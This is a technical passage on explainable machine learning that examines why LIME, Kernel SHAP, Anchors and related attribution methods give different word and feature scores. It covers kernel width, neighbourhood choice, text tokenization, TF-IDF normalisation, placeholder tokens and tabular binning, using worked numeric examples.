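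Kernel SHAP weights the altered texts differently. The table below shows how the total weight is divided for a review of 20 distinct words. The Kernel SHAP column leaves out the full and empty reviews, where the line must match the model's output exactly.

| Words missing | Text LIME, default width | Kernel SHAP | All subsets equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | 49% | 36% | 2% |
| 6 to 14 | 47% | 27% | 96% |
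| 15 or more | 3% | 36% | 2% |

LIME gives almost no weight to nearly empty reviews, so a word that matters mainly when few other words are present will tend to score higher with Kernel SHAP than with LIME. "Friendly" is an example, because it has its largest effect when added to an empty review.

The methods differ most when a prediction depends on several words together. Suppose a rule returns 1 if a long review contains all of p particular words, and 0 otherwise. In a review that contains them all, each of those words has a leave-one-out score of 1, a Shapley value of 1/p and a Banzhaf value of 1/2^(p−1). Mardaoui and Garreau's formulas imply that text LIME with a very wide kernel gives each word about 6 / ((p + 1)(p + 2)).

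| Words required | Leave-one-out | Shapley value | Banzhaf value | Text LIME, very wide kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.14 |

These differences can change how words are ranked. If the five-word model also adds 0.1 whenever "cheap" is present, the Banzhaf value ranks "cheap" above each of the five words, while the other three methods rank it below them.

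### A sign that depends on the kernel width

Changing the kernel width can reverse the sign of a word's coefficient. Mardaoui and Garreau plotted LIME's coefficient for the word "came" in one document against the width. It was negative at a width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2, so the default of 0.25 gives a positive coefficient. They know of no principled way to choose the width and consider the default unsatisfactory in many respects.

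A sign change might suggest that the word helps in some contexts and hurts in others, but it can also happen when the word always helps. Suppose the three-word review has a fourth word, "here", with a coefficient of 0.2:

L = −1 + 3 good + 1 friendly − 1 slow + 0.2 here

Adding "here" raises the probability whatever other words are present. With unlimited samples and no penalty, LIME's scores for it are:

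| Kernel width ν | Score of "here" |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.009 |
| 0.25 (default) | 0.013 |
| very wide | 0.028 |

The negative score for "here" comes from the shift described above. Deleting the word from the full review lowers the probability by 0.019, but in the narrow limit the shift lowers every score by 0.031. Leave-one-out, the Shapley value and the Banzhaf value can't produce this error, because each is an average of the word's actual effects and must lie between the smallest and the largest. LIME's regression can give a score outside that range. The same shift may have made the score for "came" negative, but confirming this would require the model's outputs on that document.

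The problem also occurs outside text. *Regional Explanations* (2026) reports that a slight change in kernel width reversed the sign of 20% of LIME's coefficients for a random forest trained on the German credit data. Some of these coefficients were probably so close to zero that a small change could reverse their sign, and sampling noise may have contributed.

Researchers have proposed several ways to choose a width. *Green LIME* (2025) recommends a small one when the model is highly non-linear, so that a straight line can fit it, but notes that many samples then have too little weight to be useful. OptiLIME, as Knab and colleagues describe it, chooses the width automatically by balancing the stability of the explanation against how well the line fits. This makes the choice reproducible, but a stable, well-fitting line may still describe edits that the user doesn't care about.

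### GLIME: building the weights into the sampling

Tan and colleagues use the link between sampling and weighting to redesign LIME. Their GLIME-Binomial method draws samples in proportion to how much they should count, then weights them equally. It converges to the same scores as the version of LIME they study, but without drawing mostly inputs that LIME would give almost no weight.

The GLIME paper mainly tests the method on images, where LIME removes patches instead of words. Its version of LIME keeps or removes each patch with equal probability and gives a sample with k patches missing a weight of e^(−k/σ²). With σ = 0.25, one missing patch reduces the weight to about one ten-millionth, so LIME's regularization penalty dominates the fit. On 100 ImageNet images at this width, the top 20 patches from different LIME runs had an overlap of only about 0.4, even with more than 2,000 samples.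 GLIME-Binomial gave stable results with 200 to 400 samples.

However, the stability at this width may not mean much. In the paper's formula, GLIME-Binomial keeps each patch with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−1/σ²)). With σ = 0.25, it would remove a given patch about once in nine million draws. For an image with 40 patches, 1,000 samples would almost always be 1,000 copies of the untouched image. Every run would then return the same scores, with no information about the patches. The results at larger widths are better evidence, since GLIME-Binomial still needed fewer samples there than LIME for similar stability.

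The gain for ordinary text LIME should be much smaller, because its cosine distance produces milder weights. In a review of 20 distinct words, the weight is 0.995 with one word missing and 0.50 with ten missing. By a common estimate, a weighted set of samples is equivalent to (Σπ)² / Σπ² equally weighted ones, which makes LIME's default 5,000 samples equivalent to about 3,200. Tan and colleagues did find GLIME-Binomial more stable on 100 IMDb reviews explained with DistilBERT, a neural language model, especially at small widths. But the results don't measure how unstable text LIME is at its default settings.

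Text LIME can apply the same idea by drawing the number of deletions k with probability proportional to π(k), choosing which words to delete at random, and giving every sample the same weight. This version has the same neighbourhood as ordinary LIME, so any difference between their explanations comes from noise or the penalty.

Other versions of GLIME do change the neighbourhood. GLIME-Gauss, for example, adds small random amounts to the input instead of removing parts of it, so it needs no reference. This suits continuous values such as pixels, but not words, which are either present or absent.

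### No neighbourhood is best for every purpose

Different neighbourhoods can give different answers, and Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) argue in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that we can't say which answer is right until someone specifies the neighbourhood. They show that eight methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and occlusion, all fit a linear function to the model but differ in the neighbourhood they use and in how they measure the error of the fit.

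Their central result is a "no free lunch" theorem. Let D be the smallest worst-case error that any linear function can achieve over all inputs. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, its worst error on some other neighbourhood is at least D.

For the probability of the three-word review, D is about 0.04, measured as an absolute error. The leave-one-out line is exact for the full review and all three single deletions, but it predicts 0.341 for a review that contains only "friendly", where the model returns 0.500. The Banzhaf line has an error between 0.019 and about 0.06 on each of the eight texts. The leave-one-out line is therefore better for predicting the effect of deleting one word, and the Banzhaf line is better for roughly describing all eight texts.

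The theorem has an exception when the model is itself linear in the features of the explanation, because D is then zero and one explanation can be exact everywhere. Han and colleagues recommend choosing methods that recover the model in this case. LIME, Kernel SHAP and occlusion all do so when the features are ones and zeros, as in the additive control.

The theorem doesn't show that the bad neighbourhood is one that anyone would care about. Han and colleagues' experiments are more informative here. They explained 100 predictions each from models of life expectancy and loan repayment, then changed the features that each method ranked least important. If the ranking is good, these changes should hardly affect the prediction. LIME, Kernel SHAP and occlusion did best when the features were set to zero, while the plain gradient and SmoothGrad did best when small random amounts were added. A benchmark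 that deletes words will likewise favour methods that delete words.

Han and colleagues also found that LIME, Kernel SHAP and occlusion gave similar explanations on these data, so the type of change seems to have mattered more than the weights. That may not hold for text models with strong interactions, such as the five-word rule above.

A neighbourhood need not be centred on the original input. *ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025) fits its line to pairs of points on either side of the nearest decision boundary, so the line describes where the label changes. Across 18 neural networks trained on tabular data, the average R², the share of variation in the model's output that the line explains, was 0.906 for one version of ABLE and 0.502 for both LIME and GLIME. But Khadka and colleagues scored each method on samples from its own neighbourhood, so part of ABLE's lead may come from an easier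 test. The equal scores for LIME and GLIME are to be expected if they share a limit.

### Tests for a difference in neighbourhood

Sweeping LIME's kernel width is the quickest test. The sweep plots each word's coefficient, with the penalty turned off, for widths between about 0.1 and 1 (10 and 100 in the code's units), and adds a run with equal weights. Drawing the samples once and changing only their weights keeps noise from making the curves jump. For a short review, the sweep can use every subset of the words.

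If the curves are flat, the width isn't causing the disagreement. If two curves cross or one changes sign, the ranking or sign depends on a setting that has no agreed value, and any report of the result should include the width. But sweeping the width doesn't test everything about the neighbourhood. In the table for the three-word review, no width brings "friendly" up to its Shapley value of 0.164.

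A more complete test is to refit both methods on the same weighted samples. This means saving one table of ones and zeros with the model's outputs, then running each method's regression on it, changing one thing at a time. For the three-word review, this test splits the gap between LIME and Kernel SHAP into two parts.

| Regression | good | friendly | slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME's sampling and weights | 0.533 | 0.090 | −0.169 |
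| Kernel SHAP's weights, line free to miss any text | 0.532 | 0.111 | −0.190 |
| Kernel SHAP's weights, line must match the full and empty reviews | 0.585 | 0.164 | −0.137 |

Switching to Kernel SHAP's weights changes the scores for "friendly" and "slow" by about 0.02 each and hardly changes the score for "good". Forcing the line through the full and empty reviews then raises all three scores by 0.053. Most of the gap in this example therefore comes from the requirement to match those two reviews, and comparing only the kernels would not reveal this.

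If a tool samples altered texts at random instead of using all subsets, it should weight each text by its intended share divided by the probability of drawing it. This only works if the tool draws the important texts often enough. If two regressions use the same samples, weights and constraints but still disagree, something else must be the cause.

The remaining test measures the surrogate's error near the original text by comparing its predictions with the model's outputs for the untouched review and for each version with one word deleted. For the three-word review at the default width, LIME's surrogate is within 0.02 of the model for each one-word deletion, but it predicts 0.80 for the untouched review instead of 0.88. This error matters to anyone who reads the scores as the effects of edits. LIME's score for "slow" is −0.169, so such a reader would expect deleting the word to raise the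 probability by 0.169, but the actual rise is 0.072.

It is best to compare two surrogates on the same texts, and on texts that neither was fitted to if there are enough of them. Han and colleagues note that LIME implementations don't usually hold out any samples, so the surrogate can overfit a small set. It is also better to report the error in units of probability than as R², because R² depends on how much the model's output varies within the neighbourhood.

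A small error doesn't show that the width is right, because small neighbourhoods are usually easier to fit. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) varied the neighbourhood from one that counted all combinations of features equally to one that changed about one feature in seven. Explanations with five coefficients became more accurate as the neighbourhood shrank, except on COMPAS. LIME's error was about 1.2 to 1.6 times that of the paper's own two methods at every setting, so changing the neighbourhood within that range didn't remove the difference.

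## How text is cut into features and how words are removed

Two methods can use the same table of ones and zeros only if each column stands for the same piece of text for both. LIME, SHAP and Anchors often cut a review into different pieces, and they don't all remove a piece in the same way.

For numerical data, LIME first sorts each number into a range. Mardaoui and Garreau point out that text LIME has no such step because the words of the document already serve as features. Instead, the user or the software has to decide how much text counts as one removable unit.

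### Four kinds of unit

By default, text LIME treats each distinct word as a unit and deletes all its occurrences together. Turning off the `bow` (bag of words) setting makes each occurrence a separate unit and also makes LIME replace removed words with the placeholder "UNKWORDZ" instead of deleting them. LIME's documentation recommends turning `bow` off only for classifiers that use word order.

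DIANNA's *Source code for lime_text*, a wrapper around the same LIME code, turns the setting off by default. ELI5 uses both kinds of sampling, with a weight of 0.7 for removing single occurrences of a word and 0.3 for removing every occurrence.

The difference is harmless if the output rises by a fixed amount for each occurrence of a word. Suppose "very" adds 0.5 to the log-odds each time it appears, and a review contains it four times. Removing all four occurrences together gives a score of 2, and removing each one alone gives four scores of 0.5, which also add up to 2. If the output depends only on whether the word is present, the four separate scores no longer add up to the score for removing them together.

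A unit can also be smaller or larger than a word. SHAP's text masker, which hides parts of a text, takes its units from the tokenizer the user supplies, and the tokenizers of neural language models often split a word into several tokens. LIME accepts a custom splitting function, which could keep "not bad" together as one unit.

Grouping words into one feature can remove a disagreement between methods. Suppose a model returns 1 if "not" and "bad" are both present and 0 otherwise. If the words are separate features, leave-one-out gives each a score of 1, while the Shapley value gives each one half. If "not bad" is a single feature, both methods give it 1. The explanation no longer distinguishes the two words, but neither affects the output without the other.

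### When the explainer and the model split a text differently

An explainer that only calls a classifier's prediction function has no access to the classifier's rules for splitting text. scikit-learn's *TfidfVectorizer* converts text to lower case, ignores punctuation and drops words of one character. Users can also set it to drop stop words (common words such as "the") or to add columns for pairs of neighbouring words. LIME splits text at every character that isn't a letter, digit or underscore, and keeps capitals. Alibi, a library that includes Anchors, uses the language-processing package spaCy, which makes punctuation marks separate tokens.

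The review "Good food, very good. I didn't wait!" comes out differently each time.

| Splitter | Units | Number |
|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn, default | good, food, very, didn, wait | 5 |
| LIME, default | Good, food, very, good, I, didn, t, wait | 8 |
| spaCy | Good, food, comma, very, good, full stop, I, did, n't, wait, exclamation mark | 11 |

The extra units "I" and "t" do little harm. The model doesn't use them, so leave-one-out and the Shapley value give them scores of exactly zero and leave the other scores unchanged. They can slightly change LIME's scores when the output being explained is a probability, because LIME's sample weights depend on the total number of units.

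The two spellings of "good" are a bigger problem. Suppose the log-odds are −1, plus 3 if "good" is present in either spelling. Treated as one unit, the word scores 3. But LIME treats "Good" and "good" as separate features, and deleting one leaves the other. Leave-one-out therefore gives both spellings zero, while the Shapley value gives each 1.5. Converting the review to lower case before passing it to either tool avoids this. Knab and colleagues list lower-casing and stop-word removal among the usual preparation steps for text LIME, so two people may have explained differently prepared versions of the same review.

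Splitting can change the prediction before any word is removed. If a tool splits "didn't" into "did" and "n't" and rejoins the pieces with a space, scikit-learn extracts the token "did" instead of "didn". The tool then explains a slightly different document. You can check for this by having the tool rebuild the review with every unit present and comparing the log-odds with those of the original text.

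Punctuation is worth checking separately. In the perturbed samples printed in Seldon's *Anchor explanations for movie sentiment*, the final full stop is sometimes replaced with "UNK", just as words are. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) compares attribution methods on artificial and natural data, including how often they favour particular tokens such as commas and full stops. It finds that the method whose explanations differ most from the others is also the most biased towards certain words or positions. It is hard to rule out that a comma really affected a neural network's prediction. But a comma can't affect the prediction of a model that uses scikit-learn's default splitting, so a clearly nonzero score for one points to a fault in how the tool rebuilds the text or what it inserts.

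### A repeated word that disappears from the rule

Take the model that returns a positive label only if "very" and "good" are both present, and a review that contains "good" once and "very" m times. LIME removes every "very" at once, so the number of repetitions makes no difference to its scores. Anchors replaces each occurrence outside the rule with probability one half. If the rule holds only "good" in place, the label stays positive as long as at least one "very" survives:

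precision("good") = 1 − 2^(−m)

If "very" occurs four times in the review, "good" alone has a precision of 0.9375, just below the default threshold of 0.95, so Anchors adds "very" to the explanation. A fifth occurrence raises the precision to 0.969, and the explanation then contains only "good".

Lopardo and colleagues proved this for an exhaustive search, then ran the default Anchors code 100 times each on a review with four occurrences of "very" and one with five. As predicted, "very" usually disappeared from the anchor at five, though the results varied somewhat between runs. Some variation is expected because 0.9375 is too close to the threshold for precision estimates to distinguish them reliably. In the same comparison, Lopardo and Garreau report that LIME gives the two words equal importance regardless of how often they occur.

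They consider the behaviour of Anchors undesirable, partly because the user doesn't control the breaking point. But the user can shift it indirectly by changing the precision threshold. At 0.99, "very" would drop out at seven occurrences instead of five, and at 0.90, at four.

The number of occurrences at which "very" drops out of the explanation also depends on the rest of the model. Lopardo and Garreau test a rule that returns a positive label if a text contains both "not" and "bad", or both "very" and "good". When "not", "bad" and "good" each occur once and "very" occurs m times, holding "good" in place preserves the label unless every "very" and at least one of "not" and "bad" are removed. The precision is 1 − 0.75 × 2^(−m), which is 0.953 at m = 4. Four occurrences are now enough to drop "very" from the explanation, but the margin is so small that different runs may disagree.

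When a model requires several words, the precision of a rule is the product of 1 − 2^(−m) over the required words it leaves out, where m is the number of times each word occurs. Suppose the model requires "good", "very" and "really", and that "very" and "really" occur five times each. Leaving out one of these two gives a precision of 0.969, but leaving out both gives 0.938, so the shortest anchor contains "good" and either "very" or "really". If they occur six times each, leaving out both gives 0.969, and "good" is enough.

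#### The unit causes this, not the search for a rule

Treating occurrences separately has a similar effect on scores. In the "very" and "good" model, adding "good" raises the output by 1 unless it comes before every "very". If "very" occurs m times and the m + 1 units are added in random order, the Shapley value of "good" is m / (m + 1), and the occurrences of "very" share the remaining 1 / (m + 1).

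| Occurrences of "very" | Precision of "good" alone | Shapley value of "good" | Each "very" | All "very" together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.750 | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| 4 | 0.938 | 0.800 | 0.050 | 0.200 |
| 5 | 0.969 | 0.833 | 0.033 | 0.167 |

If "very" were a single unit, both words would have a Shapley value of 0.5 in every row. Adding up the separate scores for its five occurrences gives only 0.167, so summing doesn't recover the score of the whole word. The difference is larger with leave-one-out, which gives the distinct word "very" a score of 1 but gives each occurrence zero when there are two or more.

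Removing every occurrence of a word and removing just one are both real edits. Testing whether the model depends on the word "very" requires removing every occurrence. Someone checking whether a small edit could change the label may care more about single occurrences, and if "very" occurs five times, removing one hardly matters.

An anchor can also repeat a word when each occurrence is a separate feature. Suppose the log-odds are −1.5 plus 1 for each "good", and a review contains the word three times. The label stays positive if at least two remain. Holding one in place gives a precision of 0.75, and holding two gives 1, so the anchor is "good, good". The model counts occurrences of the word, so the repetition isn't a display error.

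Some evidence links repetition to disagreement in real texts. Lai, Cai and Tan, in *Supplementary Material for Many Faces of Feature Importance*, report that methods generally agreed more on texts with a higher type-token ratio, the number of distinct words divided by the total number of words. But longer texts repeat more words, and agreement also fell with length, so the correlation doesn't separate the effect of repetition from that of length. For the linear support vector machine, they gave LIME outputs of 0.999 or 0.001 depending on the label, while SHAP used its explainer for linear models. Some of the disagreement on that model could therefore come from a difference in the outputs being explained.

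### Subword tokens

Comparing a word-level explanation with a subword one requires combining the subword scores into word scores. Lai and colleagues matched tokens by their character positions and added up the scores. If one tokenizer keeps "good" whole and another splits it into "go" and "od", the word's score under the second is the sum of the scores for the two pieces. If a piece spans two words, its score is divided between them in proportion to the overlap.

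They used this for attention weights, which a neural network uses to combine its tokens and which sum to 1. Adding up leave-one-out scores is less safe. Suppose the complete word "good" adds 3 to the log-odds, and the pieces "go" and "od" add nothing on their own. Removing either piece loses all 3, so the two scores add up to 6. The Shapley values are 1.5 each and add up to the correct 3. But even a sum of Shapley values can differ from the value of the whole word when the word's effect depends on other words, as the case of "very" shows.

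*DePass* (2025), an attribution method for language models, avoids double counting because its raw scores add up exactly to the model's output. Its examples show scores spread over several pieces of a word, which can make an important word look minor in a list of tokens. Adding up the scores of the pieces gives a score for the whole word.

More pieces also make sampling harder. *The Query Channel* (2026) argues that splitting text too finely gives TokenSHAP, a Shapley method for tokens, more combinations to explore with a fixed number of model calls, which may make faithful explanations harder to recover. With 5,000 calls, a method can try every combination of words in a 12-word review. If a tokenizer splits that review into 18 pieces, there are 262,144 combinations, and the same 5,000 calls cover less than 2% of them. A method's results can therefore become noisier even when the text and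 the model stay the same.

The finer split can be right, since it may match the model's input units. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) mainly uses words, because people reason about whole words, and repeats the analysis with the model's own tokens to check whether grouping them into words loses accuracy. Its example is a blood pressure reading such as 68/40, which a subword tokenizer breaks up. Word-level tools such as LIME and scikit-learn also split it, into 68 and 40, though a doctor would read it as one item.

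### Length normalisation gives neutral words an effect

With TF-IDF, deleting one word rescales the others, which can give a neutral word a score. Suppose the review is "Good service", the two words have equal idf, and the output is the TF-IDF value of "good". The coefficient is then 1 for "good" and 0 for "service", and an empty text scores 0.

Deleting "service" raises the output from 0.707 to 1, and deleting "good" lowers it to 0. Four reasonable calculations give four different pairs of scores.

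| Method | good | service |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, deleting words | 0.707 | −0.293 |
| Shapley value, deleting words | 0.854 | −0.146 |
| Text LIME, unlimited samples, no penalty | 1 | 0 |
| Coefficient × original TF-IDF value | 0.707 | 0 |

The leave-one-out score of "service" is 0.707 − 1 = −0.293. Its Shapley value is half of that, because adding "service" to an empty text changes nothing. LIME never samples the full review, and a linear function with a coefficient of 1 for "good" and 0 for "service" fits the other three texts exactly. This function predicts 1 for the full review, but the model returns 0.707.

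A model that is linear in TF-IDF values is therefore not additive in word presence, even before the logistic function is applied. The negative score for "service" isn't an error, since deleting the word does raise the output. That score measures the effect of an edit to the text, while the zero in the last row reflects the coefficient.

The same effect can put a word with a coefficient of zero into an anchor. With a constant of −0.8 added to the model, the full review has log-odds of −0.093 and a negative label, but "good" alone has log-odds of 0.2 and a positive label. When "service" is kept, the label is negative with or without "good", so "service" is an anchor with a precision of 1, while "good" has a precision of only 0.5. Lopardo and colleagues prove that words the model ignores never enter an exhaustive anchor, and they state that the proof carries over to normalised TF-IDF. In this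 example, however, the model doesn't fully ignore "service", because the word has a coefficient of zero but still counts in the denominator.

#### Where the factor of 1.36 comes from

In a longer review, each word has less influence on the denominator. With 30 words of equal idf, deleting one neutral word raises the values of the others by only 1.7%. But LIME usually deletes many words at once, which raises the remaining values much more and leads to the factor of about 1.36 that Mardaoui and Garreau derived. Words with a coefficient of zero score almost zero.

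Their formula for long documents and a very wide kernel is 3E − 2E′. E is the average factor by which TF-IDF values rise in samples where the word survives, and E′ is the same average in samples where one other given word also survives. They approximate E as 1.22 and E′ as 1.15, which gives 3 × 1.22 − 2 × 1.15 = 1.36. For a word with no coefficient, the corresponding terms cancel.

The two averages match a shortcut. When a given word survives, a third of the words are missing on average, and 1/√(2/3) is 1.22. When two given words survive, a quarter are missing, and 1/√(3/4) is 1.15. But the average of a reciprocal square root is larger than the reciprocal square root of the average. For a long text of equally weighted words, the factor without the shortcut is

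average of π(1 − u)√u ÷ average of πu(1 − u)

where u is the share of words that survive, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and π is LIME's kernel weight. This gives 1.6 for a very wide kernel and 1.31 at the default width. The figure of 1.36 fits the default runs well partly because the shortcut and the assumption of a wide kernel have opposite effects. It shouldn't be treated as a constant that also holds at other widths.

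Under the same assumptions, LIME at its default width lowers every score by about 0.65/d times the total contribution of all the words, where d is the number of distinct words. In a review of 30 distinct words whose contributions add up to 2, this lowers each word's score by about 0.04. Neutral words in a strongly positive review will therefore tend to have slightly negative scores instead of zero, and taking more samples won't remove this shift.

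LIME's score for each important word in a review should be nearly the same multiple of that word's coefficient × TF-IDF. A common factor doesn't change the ranking of these words, so normalisation alone is unlikely to be the cause if LIME and SHAP rank two of them in opposite orders. The main exceptions are short texts and texts in which a single rare or repeated word makes up much of the vector's length.

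### Deletion and placeholder tokens

By default, Anchors replaces each word it removes with "UNK". Other options on Seldon's *anchor text* reference page include replacing the word with a similar one or with one suggested by a language model. These options raise the separate question of which words plausibly occur together.

Replacing a word with "UNK" has the same effect as deleting it in a TF-IDF model whose vocabulary doesn't contain "UNK", because the placeholder adds nothing to the sum or the denominator. This isn't true if the model's features include the placeholder or pairs of words.

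Suppose the model has columns for single words and for pairs of neighbouring words. It adds 2 to the log-odds for "good" and 1 for "very good", and subtracts 4 for "not good". The review "not very good" gets log-odds of 3, because "not" and "good" aren't neighbours and so the 4 isn't subtracted.

| Word removed | Log-odds after deletion | Score with deletion | Log-odds with "UNK" | Score with "UNK" |
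|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| very | −2 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| good | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Deleting "very" puts "not" next to "good", creating a pair that wasn't in the review. Replacing "very" with the placeholder "UNK" keeps them apart. As a result, deletion ranks "very" first, while replacement ranks "good" first. A tool that scores the model's columns would instead give 2 to "good" and 1 to "very good", with no score for "very" itself.

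Placeholders also differ. If the tokenizer has no mask token, SHAP's text masker uses an ellipsis. scikit-learn ignores punctuation, so it treats "not … good" as "not good", which has the same effect as deleting the word. If the user supplies the tokenizer of BERT, a neural language model, the placeholder is "[MASK]". scikit-learn reduces this to the word "mask", which could easily have a coefficient in a model trained on reviews from the pandemic.

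When the model reads the placeholder, every score can shift. In the three-word review, suppose each placeholder adds −1.5 to the log-odds. Replacing "good" then lowers the log-odds by 3 + 1.5, so its score is 4.5 instead of 3. "Friendly" rises from 1 to 2.5. "Slow" rises from −1 to 0.5, so it appears positive although its coefficient is still −1. The log-odds are still additive in word presence, so leave-one-out, the Shapley value and LIME all return the same misleading scores.

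An equal shift for every word suggests that the placeholder itself affects the model's output. The pattern is less regular if the output depends only on whether the placeholder is present, or if the tool merges neighbouring placeholders. SHAP's text masker can replace a run of removed tokens with a single placeholder. Three neighbouring placeholders would lower the log-odds by 4.5 if kept separate, but by only 1.5 if merged.

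The choice between deleting a word and replacing it with a placeholder (masking) generally matters more for neural language models, because they process every token, including the placeholder. According to a comment in the code of ferret, a library for explaining such models, masking and removing tokens give different results. Its version of LIME implements only masking. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* tests both options for every attribution method it compares, because the choice can significantly affect how faithful the scores are. For a bag-of-words model, checking whether the placeholder is in the vocabulary is usually enough to tell whether the choice matters.

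### Tests for units and removal

Printing the units is the easiest test and often the only one needed. scikit-learn's `build_analyzer` returns the function that the model uses to split text into units, including any word pairs. LIME and SHAP can list their units too. Comparing the lists side by side makes it easy to spot two spellings of one word, separate occurrences of the same word, punctuation marks and pieces of words.

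The next step is to make LIME and SHAP use the same list of features. LIME accepts a splitting function, and SHAP's *Using custom functions and tokenizers* shows how to supply a tokenizer. For a bag-of-words model, it is simpler to write one function that both regressions can use. Its input is a row of ones and zeros, with an entry for each distinct word as the model spells it. The function builds the text from that row and returns the log-odds. If the disagreement disappears, the way the text was split or the way words were removed caused it.

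Removing the occurrences of a word one at a time isolates the effect of repetition. If the model depends only on whether the word is present, its output changes only at the last removal. If it adds a fixed amount per occurrence, the output changes in equal steps. Normalised TF-IDF usually gives uneven steps, because each removal also changes the denominator. If only the last removal matters and Anchors omits the word, reducing it to a single occurrence should bring it back into the rule.

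Setting `norm=None` in scikit-learn turns off normalisation, which may change the predictions of a model trained on normalised values, and retraining produces a different model. It is better to normalise every perturbed sample with the original review's denominator, as the wrapper function for the additive control does. The prediction for the full review then stays the same, and every method that returns scores gives "good" 0.707 and "service" 0 in the two-word example.

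The final test changes the placeholder while keeping the units and samples the same. It compares deletion, "UNK" and a nonsense string that can't be in the vocabulary. If "UNK" and the nonsense string give different scores, at least one of them is affecting the model's output. If their scores match each other but not those from deletion, the model is probably using word order or word pairs. If all three match, the placeholder isn't the cause.

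## Binning of numerical features

Text LIME has no binning step, but binning can come up when a text model also uses numbers such as document length or a sentiment score, or when someone passes TF-IDF columns to a tool built for tables. By default, tabular LIME divides each numerical feature's values into four ranges, called bins, and scores membership in the bin that contains the value being explained. Kernel SHAP scores the value itself. The two can therefore disagree about a linear model even when both explain the log-odds and neither has sampling noise.

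### How tabular LIME builds its samples

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, analysed the default code, which works as follows.

1. Divide each feature at the quartiles of the training data, so that each bin holds a quarter of the values. Record the mean and standard deviation within each bin.
2. For each perturbed sample, pick a bin at random for every feature, independently of the other features.
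3. Draw a value from that bin, using a normal distribution with the bin's mean and standard deviation, cut off at the bin's edges.
4. Run the model on the drawn values. Record a one for each feature that is in the same bin as the original and a zero for each feature that isn't.
5. Give the sample a weight of e^(−k/(2ν²)), where k is the number of zeros, and fit a ridge regression to the ones and zeros.

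The regression uses only the ones and zeros, so a value just outside the original's bin counts the same as one at the far end of the range. The neighbourhood is also broad. In LIME's code, the default width is 0.75√d for d features (Garreau and von Luxburg put the 0.75 inside the root). With three features, only one sample in 64 falls in all three of the original's bins, and a sample outside all three still has a weight of 0.41.

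LIME's *Releases* page records a switch to the cut-off normal distribution in step 3, so older versions of the software may give slightly different scores.

### The score for a linear model

Garreau and von Luxburg proved a general formula for the scores that LIME reaches with unlimited samples and no penalty. Write p for the number of bins, z for the one or zero of feature j, π for a sample's weight and E for an average over samples. Each feature that leaves its original bin multiplies the weight by r = e^(−1/(2ν²)), so the average multiplier for one feature is h = (1 + (p − 1)r) / p. For a model with output f,

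score of feature j = ph · [ph · E(πzf) − E(πf)] / [(ph − 1) · h^d]

Now suppose that f is a weighted sum of the features. For any feature k other than j, requiring j to stay in its bin replaces j's average multiplier, h, with 1/p. So ph · E(πzxₖ) equals E(πxₖ), and feature k drops out of the bracket.

For feature j itself, let m be the mean of the original's bin and o the average of the other bins' means. Then

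E(πzxⱼ) = h^(d−1) · m / p

E(πxⱼ) = h^(d−1) · [m + (p − 1) r o] / p

Since ph − 1 = (p − 1)r, the bracket comes to h^(d−1) · (p − 1) r (m − o) / p. Everything except m − o cancels in the full formula, which leaves

score of feature j = coefficient × (m − o)

The kernel width no longer appears because it lowers the weight of every sample outside the original's bin by the same factor, so it can't change the average of those samples. Strictly, m and o are means of the values LIME draws, which can differ slightly from the means of the training data.

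For linear models, Garreau and von Luxburg multiply the coefficient by the sum of (m − bin mean) over all p bins and divide by p − 1. The original's bin adds zero to the sum and the other bins add (p − 1)(m − o), so the result is the coefficient times (m − o) and the two versions agree. Their prediction matched 100 runs of LIME on linear functions of 10 and 20 features.

Suppose a feature is spread evenly from 0 to 8 and has a coefficient of 1. The four bins each have a width of 2, and their means are 1, 3, 5 and 7. A value of 3.9 is in the second bin, so its score is 3 − (1 + 5 + 7)/3 = −1.33. With the average as the reference, SHAP's formula for linear models gives 3.9 − 4 = −0.1.

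| Value | Bin | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 2 to 4 | −1.33 | −1.9 |
| 3.9 | 2 to 4 | −1.33 | −0.1 |
| 4.1 | 4 to 6 | +1.33 | +0.1 |
| 5.9 | 4 to 6 | +1.33 | +1.9 |
| 6.1 | 6 to 8 | +4.00 | +2.1 |

LIME gives the values 4.1 and 5.9 the same score, while their SHAP scores differ by a factor of 19. This can reverse the ranking of two features. Suppose document length and sentiment both have this distribution, with coefficients of 1 and 0.9 respectively, and a review has a length of 4.1 and a sentiment of 5.9. LIME ranks length first, with a score of 1.33 against 1.20 for sentiment, but SHAP ranks sentiment first, with 1.71 against 0.10 for length.

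### Jumps at bin boundaries

Garreau and von Luxburg point out that any two inputs in the same bins get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise. When they tested this on a non-linear model of wine quality, the explanations for one wine and for a new point drawn from the same bins were indistinguishable. But two nearly identical inputs on opposite sides of a bin boundary can get quite different explanations. The two researchers suggest this may account for some of the instability others have found in LIME.

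Binning also prevents the surrogate from matching the model's output throughout a bin. If the model returns the feature in the table unchanged, inputs of 4.1 and 5.9 give outputs of 4.1 and 5.9, but LIME's surrogate predicts 5 for both. SHAP's scores always add up to the output being explained minus the average output, so they add up to 0.1 for the first input and 1.9 for the second.

Garreau and von Luxburg also warn that a score may not rise steadily with the feature's value. Under their formula, the score for a linear model with a positive coefficient cannot fall as the value increases, because the bin means rise from left to right. But its absolute size can shrink and then grow again. In the example, it is 4 in the first bin, 1.33 in the two middle bins and 4 in the last.

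SHAP scores can also jump if someone bins the feature before the model receives it. In the example, replacing each value with the midpoint of its bin turns 3.9 into 3 and 4.1 into 5, so the SHAP scores become −1 and +1. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* tested this on a random forest that predicts income from census records. It replaced ages with bin midpoints in six ways and explained the same 120 predictions each time, with LIME's own binning turned off. Kernel SHAP's score for age changed by more than its run-to-run noise in all six cases, with a median change of 59 times the noise for three equal-width bins and 3.4 times for ten. LIME's score changed by more than its noise in only two cases, both with three bins.

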